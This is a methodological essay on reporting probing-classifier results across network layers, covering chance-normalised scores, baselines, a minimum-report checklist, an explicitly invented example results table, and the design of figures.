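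For macro-F1, blind guessing can score higher than always predicting the majority class, which scores zero on every other class. On voicing, majority prediction scores 0.35, while probes trained on shuffled labels score about 0.50. Using 0.50 instead of 0.35 as the chance level lowers the normalised peak score from 0.79 to 0.73. Rahul and colleagues plot the shuffled-label scores at every layer, so readers can at least see the difference.

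Rahul and colleagues name accuracy as their second metric but report it only for speaker identity. They mention "baseline-normalized probing trajectories" in their conclusion without giving a formula. They also report a macro-F1 of 0.998 for gender at the last layer, layer 48, yet their range of layers within 5% of the peak ends at layer 33. Either the score dips after layer 33 and recovers, or one of the figures is wrong. A supplementary table of all 490 scores (49 depths for ten probe settings) would show which.

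Bush and colleagues had only three layers to report and printed results for each class. Their agent has a set of 32 activations for every square of an 8 × 8 board. One of their probes reads the activations for a square and predicts in which direction the agent will next push a box off it, or that this will never happen again in the game. They trained it on 106,600 moves and tested it on 25,700 moves from other levels. The baseline is the same kind of probe reading the contents of the square instead of the activations. These are the F1 scores, with a macro average calculated from their figures:

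| Class | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Up | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Down | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Left | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Right | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |

Layers 1 and 3 have the same average, but "up" is easier to read at layer 3 and "left" at layer 1. A layer profile of macro-F1 alone would not show this difference. A high score on the common class, "never", means little, because the probe in the baseline column has an F1 of 0.96 on it while missing three of the four directions entirely.

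Bush and colleagues also repeated the comparison with probes that read a 3 × 3 patch of squares. The baseline's macro-F1 rose from 0.25 to 0.52, while the layer 2 probe's rose only from 0.93 to 0.95. Most of the probe's advantage remains, but its size depends on how much of the board the baseline can read, so both comparisons are worth reporting.

They write that many squares have the label "never" but do not give the percentage beside the scores. Their precisions and recalls imply about 90%, if the four directions are equally common. The tables could also mislead readers by giving the baseline a precision of 1.0000 for directions it never predicts, where precision is undefined (zero divided by zero). A note on how the software fills in such cases would help.

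The standard deviations of the F1 scores in the table are below 0.001, but they measure only variation across five sets of starting weights for the probe, with one trained agent and one test set.

### The minimum report

To recompute (a − c)/(1 − c), readers need the raw score a and the chance level c. To try another definition of chance, they need the label frequencies, and to replace chance with a stronger baseline, they need that baseline's score on the same items. Judging whether a difference is larger than the noise requires the number of test items and the spread. Repeating the measurement requires a description of the probe and of the activations it read. A minimum report therefore contains:

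- the raw score at every layer, and the exact metric
- the value of c for each task, and the predictor it describes
- the score of each baseline, at every layer if it varies with depth
- the label frequencies in the training and test data, and the source of the labels
- the number of test items, and of speakers, questions or other groups they come from
- the spread of the scores, and whether it covers test items, folds, probe seeds or network seeds
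- the type and size of the probe, its regularisation and how the researchers set it
- the extraction point, meaning the layer and how the researchers number it, the position within the layer, the token, and any averaging
- the rule for choosing a layer, and the data used to apply it

Raw scores need three decimal places when labels are skewed. If c is 0.90, a score rounded to two decimals can be off by 0.05 after normalisation.

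A publication should also report where the labels came from, because the source can change the score. Jia and Mu's probe for detecting ignored errors had 79.4% accuracy against labels from a language model, 12.2 points higher than always giving the most common answer. On 198 examples labelled by a person, its accuracy was 66.7%, compared with 60.6% for always giving the most common answer.

Releasing the predicted label for every test item would let readers calculate any metric based on labels, run a paired test between two layers, or resample whole speakers. For 80,000 items at 49 layers, that is 3.9 million predictions, or about 4 megabytes at one byte each. AUROC and scores in bits also require the predicted probabilities.

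Published guidance covers parts of this list. *On the data requirements of probing* recommends dataset sizes, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a comparison with randomly initialised networks, and Jiang recommends stating the network's training target with every layer profile.

### A model results table

All values in this example are invented. The researchers trained logistic-regression probes on the outputs of layers 4, 8 and 12 of a 12-layer language model, at the last token of the target word. They picked these layers before training any probes, and used validation data to set the penalty on large weights. The test set for subject number has 500 singular and 500 plural sentences. The test set for parts of speech has one word from each of 2,000 sentences. These words fall into eleven classes, the most common being nouns, with 400 words. A full report would also list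 the frequencies of the other ten classes. The chance level c is the highest accuracy possible from giving the same answer every time. The untrained scores are averages over five networks with random weights.

| Task | Layer | Accuracy | c | Untrained network | Chance-normalised score (95% interval) | Error reduction against untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject number | 4 | 0.720 | 0.500 | 0.620 | 0.44 (0.38–0.50) | 0.26 |
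| Subject number | 8 | 0.860 | 0.500 | 0.610 | 0.72 (0.68–0.76) | 0.64 |
| Subject number | 12 | 0.850 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.70 (0.66–0.74) | 0.63 |
| Part of speech | 4 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.75 (0.73–0.77) | 0.50 |
| Part of speech | 8 | 0.784 | 0.200 | 0.560 | 0.73 (0.71–0.75) | 0.51 |
| Part of speech | 12 | 0.720 | 0.200 | 0.540 | 0.65 (0.63–0.67) | 0.39 |

The intervals cover the sampling of test items only, because the researchers probed a single trained network.

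A correct summary would be "At layer 8, linear probes made 72% fewer errors than the best constant answer on subject number and 73% fewer on part of speech. They made 64% and 51% fewer errors, respectively, than probes on untrained networks."

This summary would overclaim: "The network represents number and part of speech equally well at layer 8, and it works out part of speech first, at layer 4."

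The first half of that summary equates similar normalised scores with equal knowledge, even though the tasks differ when compared with untrained networks. The second half relies on a gap of 1.6 percentage points between layers 4 and 8, which needs a paired test. Even a significant gap would not show that the network computes part of speech at layer 4, because the table has no scores for layers 1 to 3 and an untrained network already reaches 0.600 at layer 4.

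### Figures

A plot of raw scores needs a chance line for each task, drawn at the value of c used in the text. An accuracy of 70% is only about 3 points better than always giving the majority answer, but it looks high next to the 33% that Jia and Mu give as chance in their figure.

Tasks with different chance levels should share an axis only after normalisation. On a raw axis, the model table's layer 8 probes would appear at 0.860 and 0.784, a gap that nearly disappears after correcting for guessing. Different metrics should have separate panels. One panel by Rahul and colleagues combines accuracy for speaker identity with macro-F1 for gender and dialect, although the caption identifies which is which. Their captions also identify the shaded bands as one standard deviation across folds. An unlabelled band could show a standard deviation, a standard error or a 95% interval.

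If a plotted quantity is normalised, the caption should give the formula. In their caption for a plot of surprisal, a language model's prediction error, Cheng and colleagues explain that they divided it by the logarithm of the vocabulary size to make models comparable. Batra and colleagues plot "normalized probe performance" without giving a formula in the caption. If they rescaled each curve by its own minimum and maximum, a gain of 0.3 points across layers would look as large as a gain of 30 points.

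When networks have different numbers of layers, the horizontal axis can show fractional depth, as long as it is labelled as such. Batra and colleagues label theirs as the layer number divided by the number of layers. The legend should give each network's number of layers. Markers at the measured layers keep readers from inferring more detail from a smooth line than a 12-layer network can provide.

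A heat map with a row for each task and a column for each layer is easy to misread if each row has its own colour scale. If one task's normalised score varies between 0.90 and 0.91 and another's between 0.10 and 0.90, both rows run from the lightest to the darkest shade, and the first task seems to have a sharp peak. Using a single colour scale for all rows avoids this. If researchers want separate scales to make the peaks visible, they should say so in the caption and label each row with its minimum and maximum.
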